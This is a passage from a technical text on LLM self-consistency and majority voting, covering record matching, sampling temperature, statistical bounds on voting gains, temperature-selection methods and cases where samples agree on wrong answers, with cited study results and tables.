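|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 10% only | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The same materials under standard names, and the same amount | 5% and 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same materials, whatever the amount | One merged record, written as 10% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

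Strict matching loses a true record because it splits the record's votes, and loose matching loses the same record because it merges two real materials into one. If the software instead returned every amount in the merged group, it would accept the false 15% record because of the votes for the other two, and precision would fall to 0.67.

Matching list items by word overlap can merge different materials and separate two names for the same one. "Polystyrene, silica, 5%" and "polystyrene, silica, 10%" share two of their four distinct words, an overlap of 0.5. "Polystyrene, silica, 5%" and "PS, SiO₂, 5%" share one of five, an overlap of 0.2. Any cut-off between those values makes both errors.

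In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) compared safety analyses from different models. They first matched items by identifier, but this was too strict and gave 100% disagreement when the models had used synonyms. They then switched to word overlap with a cut-off of 0.4. A check with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, gave a match rate 43 to 61 percentage points higher. They treat that higher rate as an upper bound because a looser test can also accept wrong matches.

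In *FIRME* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored how similar names from investor calls were to entries in a register, and two people checked a sample of the accepted matches. A cut-off of 0.8 matched 35.5% of the names, and 94.5% of those matches were right. Lowering the cut-off to 0.7 matched 41.7%, but only 85.0% were right. For every 1,000 names, the lower cut-off would add about 19 correct matches and 43 wrong ones.

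Sentences with similar wording can have opposite meanings. Because models don't always copy exactly, Tan and colleagues counted a quoted sentence as found if its weighted word similarity to the reference sentence was at least 0.8. One of their examples of a contradiction is "Zully donated her kidney" and "Zully never donated her kidney", which have a similarity of 0.89 using plain word counts. A vote that merged sentences on that basis could combine the two sides of the contradiction it was meant to find.

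A language model can do the matching instead. In *Noise or Nuance* (2025), a study of filling in knowledge bases, a model that judged the consensus scored higher than a simple counter, which treated "NYC" and "New York City" as two answers. But the matching model can also make mistakes, and they may resemble the extraction mistakes. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) describes a method that groups similar facts from many answers and keeps the groups above a minimum size, so it needs a grouping rule and a tuned threshold.

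When items are exact spans of the source text, voting doesn't require comparing names. *Named Entity Recognition of Historical Texts via Large Language Model* (2025) describes a majority vote across three runs on each token's label, with no label assigned if there is a tie. This works because every run labels the same tokens. It wouldn't work for polymer records, whose parts are scattered across a paper.

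Records with several fields need a rule for each field. *ExtractBench* (2026) describes a vote among up to five extraction systems that first standardises capital letters, spaces and dates. It then aligns the rows of a list by an identifying field, not by position, since one missing row would shift every row below it. Leaving out a field counts as a vote that the field is empty. When most systems leave a field empty but one or two give a value, the field goes to a further check against the page. An ordinary majority vote would drop that value, even if it was correct.

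## What a majority vote gains at different temperatures

Raising the temperature makes repeated answers differ more, and a majority vote can improve on a single answer only where the answers differ. But a higher temperature also usually makes each answer less accurate. Voting can therefore improve accuracy more at a high temperature than at a low one, yet the high-temperature vote can still be less accurate than the low-temperature vote.

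Most of the theory covers questions with two possible answers. It also suits extraction, because a majority vote on list items decides separately whether each candidate belongs in the list.

### Three votes on one question

Liu gives every question its own chance, here called p, that a single answer to it is right. For a true item, p equals the inclusion probability q, and for a false item it equals 1 − q. By the binomial formula from the worked example, three votes succeed with probability

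3p² − 2p³

If a single answer is correct with probability p, taking the majority of three answers changes that probability by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). A probability of 0.7 rises to 0.784, and one of 0.4 falls to 0.352. The change is zero when p is 0, 0.5 or 1. The largest gain is 9.6 points, at p = 0.79, and the largest loss is also 9.6 points, at p = 0.21.

Models with the same average accuracy can therefore gain very different amounts from a majority vote. The next table compares three invented models that each answer 70% of questions correctly.

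| Chance of a right answer | Correctness correlation | One answer | Three votes | Eleven votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on 70% of questions, 0 on the rest | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 on half of the questions, 0.5 on the other half | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 on every question | 0 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Correctness correlation measures how strongly two answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If μ is the average of p over all questions and ν is the average of p², the formula is

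ρ = (ν − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ))

Here μ is the accuracy of a single answer, and ν is the share of questions on which two answers are both right. The correlation is 1 when the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and 0 when every question has the same p.

At temperature zero, the correlation between samples is close to 1 because repeated answers hardly vary. Suppose a model answers in one token, and the right answer scores one point above the wrong one on 80% of questions and one point below it on the other 20%. At T = 0.2, a single answer is right 79.6% of the time, and three votes raise that to 80.0%. At T = 1, a single answer is right only 63.9% of the time. Three votes raise that to 69% and eleven to 77%, which is still below a single answer at T = 0.2. No number of votes can raise accuracy above 80%, because a large vote on single decisions returns the greedy answer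 at every temperature. In this example, voting only recovers accuracy lost by sampling at a higher temperature.

### What two answers per question reveal

Estimating p for each question would take many answers. Liu proves that two answers per question, marked against a key, are enough to bound what voting can achieve.

If each answer is independently correct with probability p, two answers differ in correctness with probability 2p(1 − p). Taking a majority vote of three answers instead of using one changes accuracy by p(1 − p)(2p − 1). Since 2p − 1 lies between −1 and 1, accuracy rises or falls by at most p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two answers differ in correctness.

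Liu had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, judge twice at T = 0.2 whether a sentence answers a question. On 8,192 examples, both answers were right 6,869 times, both were wrong 1,272 times, and exactly one was right 51 times. The two answers therefore disagreed 0.62% of the time, so a majority vote of three can change accuracy by at most about 0.31 points in either direction. Allowing for sampling error and for choosing among 18 settings, Liu's upper limit on the gain from three votes is 0.46 points. The limit for five votes is about 3% larger. The measured changes in accuracy were +0.01 points for three votes and −0.03 for five.

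When a question has only two possible answers, two answers differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so the limit on a majority vote's gain can be estimated without an answer key. If two runs over the same documents differ on 12 items, a majority of three runs should correct at most about six more decisions than it spoils. This estimate is rough, because another pair of runs might differ on eight items or 16, but it requires only one extra run.

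Liu also proves that three votes beat one answer whenever pairs of answers with exactly one right are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. The proof considers the worst case for voting, in which the model always gets some questions right and has the same probability p of getting each of the others right. On those others, exactly one of two answers is right with probability 2p(1 − p), and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)². The first probability is more than twice the second only if p is above one half, in which case voting helps on all those questions.

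Llama 3.1-8B at T = 2 judged whether two long questions ask the same thing. In 6,144 pairs of answers, both were right 2,868 times, exactly one was right 2,310 times, and both were wrong 966 times. The condition holds because twice 966 is 1,932, which is less than 2,310. The gain from a majority vote of three depends on how p, the probability that a single answer is right, varies across questions. In the least favourable case, the model always answers 24% of the questions correctly and has p = 0.54 on the rest, and the vote gains 1.7 points. In the most favourable case, it gains 8.0 points. Allowing for sampling error lowers the minimum gain to 0.7 points. Liu then drew a third answer for 1,024 of the examples and measured a gain of 3.2 points.

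A model can fail the test and still gain from voting. Llama at T = 1 fails it on the sentence-and-question task, but three votes still added 1.4 points there.

Both results assume that the answers to a question are independent. Liu deliberately broke that assumption by copying each generated answer three times. The first two answers then always agreed, so the calculation predicted no change from voting, but accuracy with more votes differed from the prediction by up to 0.78 points. A service that returns stored answers to repeated requests could mislead a user in the same way.

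### Three small models at two temperatures

Liu's main experiment used 8,192 examples from each of two tasks, the same sentence-and-question task and spotting duplicate questions. Three small open-weight models answered each example yes or no, without writing out any reasoning, five times at each of T = 0.2, 1 and 2. The table leaves out T = 1. Its last two columns show the accuracy of one answer plus the measured gain from five votes. These sums may be off by about a third of a point because Liu estimated the accuracy and the gain from different numbers of answers.

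| Task and model | Correlation, T = 0.2 | Correlation, T = 2 | One answer, T = 0.2 | One answer, T = 2 | Five votes, T = 0.2 | Five votes, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.23 | 65.3 | 60.2 | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| Duplicates, Phi-4-mini | 0.95 | 0.70 | 70.6 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| Duplicates, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.86 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Sentence and question, Llama 3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.42 | 80.7 | 75.5 | 80.8 | 78.0 |
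| Sentence and question, Phi-4-mini | 0.87 | 0.52 | 83.0 | 80.2 | 83.0 | 82.2 |
| Sentence and question, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.87 | 84.2 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 84.0 |

On the duplicate-question task, raising Llama's temperature from 0.2 to 2 lowered the accuracy of a single answer by about five points. A majority vote over five answers changed accuracy by −0.06 points at temperature 0.2 and by +2.57 points at temperature 2. With voting, accuracy at temperature 2 was still lower than at 0.2, by about two and a half points on this task and almost three points on the other.

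Majority voting was noticeably more accurate at high temperature only for Phi-4-mini on duplicate questions, by about 0.7 points. Its single answers were already slightly better at T = 2, and each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference could be chance. Voting could improve Qwen's accuracy very little at any temperature, because its samples still repeated the same answers at T = 2.

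Voting can still reverse a comparison between models. On the sentence-and-question task, Phi at T = 2 trailed Llama at T = 0.2 by 0.86 points with one answer but led by 1.04 points after five votes. Someone who plans to take five votes should therefore compare models on five votes. But Phi at T = 0.2 beat both with a single answer, so the reversal doesn't justify running Phi at T = 2.

A large gain can also come from a low starting accuracy. In another test, Liu ran Phi at T = 2 with a prompt whose wording changed at random between calls. Three votes raised accuracy from 76.5% to 81.2%, a bigger gain than any in the table, but one answer to a single plainly worded prompt was right 84.3% of the time on the same examples.

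### Recent models and repeated scores

A majority vote can gain even less with newer models. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) tested four models on judging whether students' explanations in 900 conversations about mathematics met each point of a marking scheme. The majority verdict of three human raters served as the answer key. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

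| Model | One answer, T = 0 | One answer, T = 1 | Seven votes, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.564 | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.668 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.708 | 0.701 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.714 | 0.713 | 0.720 |

Using seven votes instead of one produced no significant improvement. Repeated answers from the same model agreed with one another at 0.89 to 0.97 on a similar scale, far more than they agreed with the human raters, so most errors recurred in every run.

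The jump for the two smaller models between T = 0 and T = 1 is odd. If each verdict were a single yes-or-no choice, greedy decoding would give about the same verdicts as seven votes at T = 1. But the models wrote 40 to 50 tokens per answer, so perhaps the text before the verdict led to wrong verdicts more often under greedy decoding. Another difference between the runs could also explain the jump. I would want to see the T = 0 run repeated before concluding that a higher temperature helps small models with this kind of task.

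Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, found a clearer case of a higher temperature giving better accuracy after averaging. GPT-5.4 scored four responses to each query from 1 to 10, and was counted as right only if it gave the best response the highest score, with no ties for first. With one score per response, accuracy was between 71% and 73% at every temperature. Averaging eight scores per response raised accuracy to 77.1% at T = 0 and 81.5% at T = 1.

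This method averages scores instead of counting votes, which changes the effect of temperature. With one score per response, 20.4% of the queries at T = 1 ended in a tie for first place, which counted as an error. With eight scores, only 4.5% did. If a model scores one response sometimes 7 and sometimes 8, but always scores another 7, eight samples at T = 1 will usually separate the two, while eight nearly identical answers at T = 0 may not. A majority vote discards most of this information because it only records whether an answer's vote share is above or below one half. For extraction, the nearest equivalent to averaging scores is ranking items by vote share instead of just accepting or rejecting them.

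### When there are many possible answers

With more than two possible answers, the accuracy of the vote also depends on whether the wrong answers match. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an example with 20 stored answers to a question, eight of them right and identical. A vote among nine of the 20 picks the right answer 20.5% of the time when all 12 wrong answers are the same, and 97.8% of the time when all 12 are different.

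Liu's guarantee of a gain still applies, since an answer with more than half of the votes always wins. The limit on the size of the gain no longer applies, because the right answer can also win with fewer than half of the votes. When Qwen3-14B answered 496 school mathematics problems at T = 0.7, a single answer was right 91.9% of the time. More than half of nine answers were right on 92.7% of the problems, but the most frequent of the nine answers was right on about 93.3%.

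In extraction, deciding whether a record belongs in the list is a two-answer question, but a field such as company name can have many possible values. The limit for two-answer questions therefore doesn't apply to the gain from taking the most frequent company name in nine answers.

Extra votes also help less once there are already many. Gui and colleagues compared nine votes with 17 on 3,600 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort. The eight extra votes raised accuracy by 0.19 to 0.56 points.

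### The best temperature for a given number of samples

When a model reasons before it answers, a higher temperature can change which answer is most frequent, so a majority vote over high-temperature samples can do more than recover the greedy answer. Du and colleagues tested this with two common ways of combining a model's answers. They scored 13 models by majority vote on 200 competition mathematics problems, and 13 models by coverage on 100 short programming problems, where a model got credit if any of its programs passed the tests. Each model answered every problem 256 times at each temperature. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

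For a fixed number of samples, accuracy rose with temperature to a single, fairly flat peak and then fell. The peak came at a low temperature with few samples and moved to higher temperatures as the number of samples grew, but only slowly beyond about 32 samples.

The reason is the trade-off from the worked example: cold samples add little to one another, and hot ones need more votes to settle.

The best range also depended on the model. Du and colleagues suggest temperatures of about 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task. Fine-tuning on a task tends to make a model more certain of its next token, so a higher temperature causes fewer errors. Du and colleagues measured this certainty by the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, where p is a token's probability. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and 0.69 if two tokens are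 equally likely. Models with a lower average entropy on a task tended to have a higher best temperature. The correlation between the two was −0.90 for mathematics and −0.78 for programming.

Li and colleagues found the same shift in their experiments on settled votes. They count a vote as settled when five more answers per question change the number of correct results by less than one question. Below that point, the fewer samples they took, the lower the best temperature was. After ten answers, a vote at T = 1 may be less accurate than one at T = 0.6, even if it would be more accurate with enough answers.

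Coverage depends on the number of samples in a similar way. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) had four models, including Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, answer programming, mathematics and reasoning questions at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically 1,500 times at each. Nearly every question had a single best temperature. If greedy decoding solved a question, the success rate on that question started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose. If greedy decoding failed, the rate started at 0, rose to a peak and then fell.

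A question's hardness can be measured as the number of samples that gives a 63% chance of at least one right answer. A question with a 5% success rate per sample has a hardness of about 19.5. With 20 samples, temperature hardly matters for questions with a success rate of 50% or 0.01%. Some sample will almost certainly solve the first kind, and almost certainly none will solve the second. The result depends on questions with success rates of roughly 1% to 15%, so the best temperature for 20 samples is the one that works best on those questions. With 1,000 samples, the result depends on much harder questions.

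Different questions have different best temperatures, but mixing temperatures within one set of samples may gain little over choosing a single temperature well. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture and found that it beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples. Most of that advantage disappeared once they chose the single temperature to suit the number of samples. Suppose two questions each have a 5% success rate at their own best temperature and almost none at the other's. Splitting the samples evenly between the two temperatures gives each question the equivalent of 2.5% per sample, so a temperature in between that gives both questions 3% does better.

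Coverage is the measure closest to the recall of a union, and it doesn't account for precision. Wrong answers can hurt a majority vote but don't lower coverage, which probably explains why Du and colleagues found that the best temperature for coverage was on average 0.09 higher than the best temperature for voting on the same mathematics problems.

### Choosing a temperature without labelled data

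Trying every temperature requires an answer key. Du and colleagues designed a method called TURN (Turning Point Temperature Selection) that uses only the model's own probabilities. It works as follows:

1. Choose a grid of temperatures, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on.
2. Pick a problem at random from the task and generate one answer at each temperature. Repeat this for more problems.
3. For every answer, calculate the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each step and average over the steps. To save time, Du and colleagues use only the 1,000 most likely tokens.
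4. Average these entropies over the problems for each temperature, and take the logarithm.
5. Find the first temperature at which the curve of log entropy stops flattening and starts to steepen. This is the entropy turning point.
6. Use that temperature for a majority vote, and add 0.1 if one right answer is enough and a test can identify it.

Here is the fifth step with invented numbers:

| Temperature | Average entropy | Log entropy | Rise since the previous temperature |
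|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | −1.61 | |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | −1.35 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | −1.14 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | −0.97 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 | −0.78 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | −0.36 | 0.42 |

The rises shrink up to T = 0.7 and grow after it, so the turning point is 0.7.

Entropy rises with temperature anyway, because the softmax flattens the probabilities. To check whether this explained the sharp rise, Du and colleagues measured entropy at higher temperatures while making the model follow its own greedy text. Entropy stayed low, so the sharp rise comes from what the model writes at high temperatures, where one unsuitable token makes further unsuitable tokens more likely, much like in the garbled answers that GPT-4o gave near T = 2. A higher temperature mostly adds variety among sensible tokens until the turning point, after which the answers start to become incoherent.

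The next table compares the temperatures the method chose with the ranges in which a vote of 128 answers came within two points of its best accuracy on mathematics.

| Model | Kind | Good range | TURN's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | General | 0.3–0.7 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | General | 0.5–0.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | General | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned on mathematics | Task-tuned | 0.5–1.5 | 0.9 |
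| Llemma-7B, tuned on mathematics | Task-tuned | 0.7–1.5 | 1.1 |

The method chose a temperature within the good range for 12 of the 13 models on mathematics and 11 of the 13 on programming. On average, it was 0.3 points less accurate than the best temperature on mathematics and 0.6 points less accurate on programming. A sensible fixed temperature did almost as well. T = 0.7 lost 0.8 points on mathematics, which is only one more problem out of 200 than the method lost, and T = 0.9 lost 0.9 points on programming. The method's main benefit is avoiding bad choices, since T = 0.1 lost 8.6 points on mathematics and 22.5 on programming.

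The method needs only about 40 sampled answers per temperature, which gave nearly the same result as 800. But it also needs the model's next-token probabilities and a temperature setting, so it can't be used with many of the leading hosted models. Du and colleagues didn't test it on extraction. Most tokens in an extracted list are copied from the text or required by the format, and these have almost no entropy at any reasonable temperature. The average entropy might therefore be a poor guide to the few tokens that decide whether an item is included. A sensible variant would measure entropy only where the model starts a new item or ends the list.

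### A wider range, but still a choice

Voting reduces how much some models lose at a poor temperature. In Liu's experiment, raising T from 0.2 to 2 lowered Llama's score on each task by about five points with one answer and by less than three with five votes. Phi's drop on the sentence-and-question task shrank from 2.8 points to about 0.9.

On longer reasoning tasks, more votes can instead make the choice of temperature matter more. Li and colleagues reported the average accuracy over ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 and the accuracy at the best one. The next table gives both figures for four of their 15 models on school mathematics problems.

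| Model | Ten answers: average | Ten answers: best | Forty answers: average | Forty answers: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 46.1 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.6 | 72.0 | 72.2 | 78.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6 | 86.1 | 86.3 | 88.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 94.9 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 96.2 |

For Mistral, the difference between the best temperature and the average one rose from 2.8 to 5.7 points when the number of answers increased from 10 to 40. Across all 15 models, it grew for eight, stayed the same for two and shrank for five. More votes help a lot at high temperatures and very little at low ones, so adding them can widen the difference between temperatures. The strongest model in the table loses less than a point at an average temperature with either 10 or 40 answers.

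Li and colleagues tried to spare users from choosing a temperature by adjusting it for each question. Their method draws five answers and compares the gap between the vote shares of the two leading answers with a threshold. The threshold is 1.16 divided by the square root of the number of answers, or 0.18 for 40 answers. The method lowers the temperature by 0.1 if the gap is well below the threshold, so that the votes concentrate, and raises it by 0.1 if the gap is well above. It continues until it has drawn half of the answers, adjusts the temperature once more, and then draws the rest.

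This raised Mistral's average over the ten starting temperatures from 51.5 to 52.8, and Llama's from 72.2 to 74.1. Both were still about five or six points below the best result from a well-chosen starting temperature. Two adjustments of 0.1 can't move a question from T = 0.1 to T = 0.8, so the starting temperature still mattered.

The best temperature for a model can also change from one task to the next. *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that start from masked text and fill it in over many steps. With a majority vote over ten answers, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 increased accuracy on school mathematics from 77.1% to 78.3%, but lowered it on harder mathematics from 40.1% to 39.5% and on a test of common misconceptions from 59.0% to 58.7%. These differences are small enough that either temperature would work.

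Temperature can change how often a model's answers agree while barely changing the accuracy of a single answer. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy on forecasting questions stayed near 37% from T = 0.2 to about T = 1.6, while agreement between its answers fell steadily from 66% at T = 0.2 to 30% at T = 2. With ten answers per question, the vote shares at T = 0.2 and T = 1.6 would be quite different, so a vote threshold chosen at one temperature would need resetting at the other.

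## When the samples agree on a wrong answer

A vote share is a good guide to whether an answer is true only if the model's mistakes vary between samples, and often they don't. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a mistake self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 samples at T = 0.5 repeat it. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer mistakes that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

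Disagreement between samples doesn't reveal self-consistent errors. One detector in the tests grouped the sampled answers by meaning and treated a wide spread as a sign of error. On science questions answered by Llama 3.1-8B, the probability that it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one was 0.88 for errors that varied between samples and 0.46 for self-consistent errors. Guessing would give 0.5. The low score follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, since 15 identical answers have no spread.

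Strong models make fewer errors, but voting may have little effect on those that remain. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school entrance exam and found that five votes recovered only 18 of 1,037 questions for GPT-5.

### Finding the right answer and selecting it

Li and Li (2026), in *From Discovery to Decision*, separate whether drawing more samples finds the right answer, which raises coverage, from whether it makes the right answer win the vote. They used a public collection of 10,000 answers to each problem from two Llama 3 models, sampled at a temperature of 0.6. The models date from 2024, but few newer ones have so many stored answers. The next table gives the results on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset.

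| Answers per problem | 70B model: coverage | 70B model: vote | 8B model: coverage | 8B model: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80.0% | 58.6% | 66.4% | 38.8% |
| 64 | 89.1% | 60.7% | 78.8% | 42.0% |
| 256 | 93.1% | 61.0% | 87.0% | 43.1% |
| 1,024 | 95.2% | 60.4% | 91.6% | 43.2% |

The larger model produced the right answer at least once for almost every problem, yet the accuracy of the vote stayed near 60%. A right answer with a probability of 1% appears in 16 samples about 15% of the time and in 1,024 samples almost always. It still loses the vote to a wrong answer with a probability of 30%, and more samples make that result more certain.

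As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of questions whose most probable answer is right, a limit that Bay and Yearick (2026) call the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. The most common of the 10,000 stored answers was right on 60.2% of the problems for the larger model and 43.0% for the smaller one. The votes levelled off at almost exactly these accuracies. On easier school mathematics, the larger model's coverage was only 2.4 points above the accuracy of its vote at 16 samples.

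In extraction, a union of more samples likewise keeps collecting true items, while a majority vote on the same samples stops improving.

The right answer usually appears early enough to win. It can't catch up if, for example, it first appears when a wrong answer has five votes and only three calls remain. On the larger model's MATH problems, the right answer came too late in only about 10% of the 16-call votes in which it appeared but lost. In 38% of those votes, it led at some point and then fell behind.

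Li and Li also prove that once the leading answer's margin over every rival exceeds the number of calls left, further calls can't change the result. In two tests with a maximum of 16 calls, stopping at that point cut the number of calls by 28 to 30% and left every final answer unchanged, including the wrong ones.

When the most likely answer is wrong, a vote over many answers is less accurate than a single answer. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared the expected accuracy of a 64-answer vote with that of a single answer on graduate-level science questions. The vote was worse on 56.6% of the questions for one small model and on 65.7% for another. These percentages don't reflect how much accuracy was lost on each question, so they overstate the damage to average accuracy.

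High agreement does not guarantee a right answer either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, sampled 50 answers per question at T = 1 from three sizes of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. On the same kind of science question, the largest version was the most consistent, giving its most common answer 89% of the time on average. However, it was no more accurate than the mid-sized version, and its agreement was the weakest guide to correctness. When more than 80% of its answers to a question matched, the shared answer was still wrong 48% of the time. That last figure is uncertain because students on a graduate course ran the tests separately and did not record the exact model versions.

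### Why concentrated errors win votes

An invented case from Li and Li shows how much a vote depends on whether the wrong answers match. A model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, a wrong answer with probability 0.6, and no usable answer with probability 0.1. Li and Li split the 0.6 equally among more and more different wrong answers and calculate how often the right answer wins a vote of 16 calls, with ties going to the wrong answer.

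| Different wrong answers | Probability of each | Right answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 27.7% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 53.0% |
| 8 | 0.075 | 71.9% |
| 16 | 0.038 | 83.0% |
| 32 | 0.019 | 88.7% |

In every row, each call is right 30% of the time, and coverage over 16 calls is 99.7%. The right answer gets 4.8 votes on average. If there is only one possible wrong answer, it gets 9.6 votes, but if there are 32, each gets only 0.3. Correctness correlation is no help in distinguishing these cases because it depends only on whether answers are right.

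Li and Li prove that merging wrong answers can never help the right answer win. This matters for the rules that match extracted records, because standardizing names combines the votes for different wordings of a false fact as well as a true one.

Reasoning before answering seems to make a model's wrong answers agree more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which kept training and size the same in each comparison. Each model answered every question eight times at T = 0.6, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, this chance rose from 0.30 with reasoning off to 0.49 with reasoning on. It rose in all ten comparisons, across two models and five sets of questions.

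The reasoning mode also made the models right more often. On average, the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled on the MATH problems, where voting fixed about a quarter of the remaining errors in either mode. Models that always reason, as several leading ones now do, may therefore make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to fix by voting.

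Althoubi tried seven ways to weight votes by signs of confidence, such as the model's token probabilities or the length of its reasoning. Across 280 combinations of method, model and question set, none was significantly better than a plain majority vote. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Shuffling words and raising the temperature

Li and Li tested whether breaking up repeated errors would help a real model. The task was to sort 16 words and keep any duplicates, which ordinary software does perfectly. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, sorted each list 16 times at T = 0.7. In one version the words came in the same order every time, and in the other Li and Li shuffled them before each call.

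On 256 lists, shuffling raised the accuracy of the vote from 57.4% to 78.5%. The accuracy of a single answer fell by 0.2 points, which is well within chance. The most common wrong answer received an average of 4.0 votes without shuffling and 2.8 with it. The model made about as many mistakes with shuffling as without it, but they matched less often.

They repeated the test on 384 new lists and again included a third version, which kept the original order and raised the temperature to 1.

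| Version | One answer | Vote of 16 | Coverage | Vote after a validity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, T = 0.7 | 33.5% | 59.6% | 95.3% | 89.1% |
| Shuffled order, T = 0.7 | 32.3% | 74.2% | 98.7% | 92.2% |
| Same order, T = 1 | 36.5% | 76.6% | 97.9% | 92.5% |

The higher temperature raised the vote by 16.9 points, and shuffling raised it by 14.6. On the first 256 lists, shuffling raised it more, by 21.1 points compared with 16.8 for temperature. The two methods are about equally good on this task.

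The reasons for the two gains may differ. Shuffling left single answers about as accurate as before, so its gain must come from how the errors are spread. The higher temperature also made single answers three points more accurate, which could account for some of its gain. Accuracy doesn't usually rise with temperature, and the test doesn't show why it did here. Temperature can change the ranking of answers that take many tokens, such as a sorted list or the company names in the worked example.

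Temperature can't change which answer is most likely in a single-token choice, and the multiple-choice results are closer to that case. Li and Li gave the same model 768 questions with up to ten options each and sampled 16 answers per question. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 lowered the accuracy of the vote by 0.3 points, and shuffling the options at 0.7 raised it by 0.3 points. Across the combinations of temperature and option order, the right answer appeared among the samples but lost the vote on 11.5 to 13.3% of the questions.

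Shuffling the options made the wrong choices match less often. Two wrong answers to the same question matched 69% of the time at first, 68% at T = 1 and 63% with shuffled options. The drop was too small to change many winning answers. An error in sorting may depend on the order of the words, while an error about law or chemistry probably comes from what the model has learned, which neither method changes.

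### Checks, judges and overrides

Checking the answers before the vote helped more than either kind of variety, as the last column of the table shows. Li and Li discarded every answer that didn't contain exactly the 16 original words, and then took the vote. With the shuffled lists, this corrected 69 results and spoiled none, because every right answer passes the check and only wrong ones are removed. With the check in place, shuffling added just three points. ARIS similarly drops triggers whose words don't appear in the passage. In extraction, a check like this is safe only if it accepts every form that a correct item can take.

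A second model call that picks among the answers is riskier. Li and Li stopped some multiple-choice votes after 12 of 16 calls and asked each of five small models to choose from its own answers, with one explanation shown for each answer. Where the right answer could no longer win the vote, the judge picked it 34% of the time, compared with 15% when the model answered the question again. But where the right answer was already winning, the judge dropped it 29% of the time. Over all the questions, the judge did no better than running the last four calls and counting their votes.

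*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting rescues, where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, separately from regressions, where it replaces a right majority answer with a wrong one. In its experiments, methods that only pick among the sampled answers often failed because none of those answers was right.

### Withholding answers when samples disagree

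A system can leave a question unanswered when the samples disagree, instead of always returning the winner of a vote. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared the two approaches on agents, which are language models that work through a task in several steps with tools. The agents answered 200 questions that require combining facts from two Wikipedia articles. They could search for titles, open articles and give a final answer. Four models each ran ten times per question at T = 0.7.

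The next table compares voting with a filter that answers only when all three runs agree. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Model | One run | Vote of ten | Answered, three runs agree | Right, among answered | Right, among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 78.0% | 53.8% | 87.2% | 46.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 83.5% | 61.8% | 87.8% | 54.3% |
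| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 88.1% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 71.7% | 64.7% | 73.4% | 47.5% |

Ten votes added 4.4 points for Llama, 2.0 for Claude and 0.9 for GPT-5, while Gemini lost 0.4. Mehta attributes the small gains to early mistakes. An agent that searches for the wrong person at the second step usually continues on the wrong track, and other runs may make the same mistake. The filter raised accuracy on the answered questions by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but by only 1.2 for Gemini.

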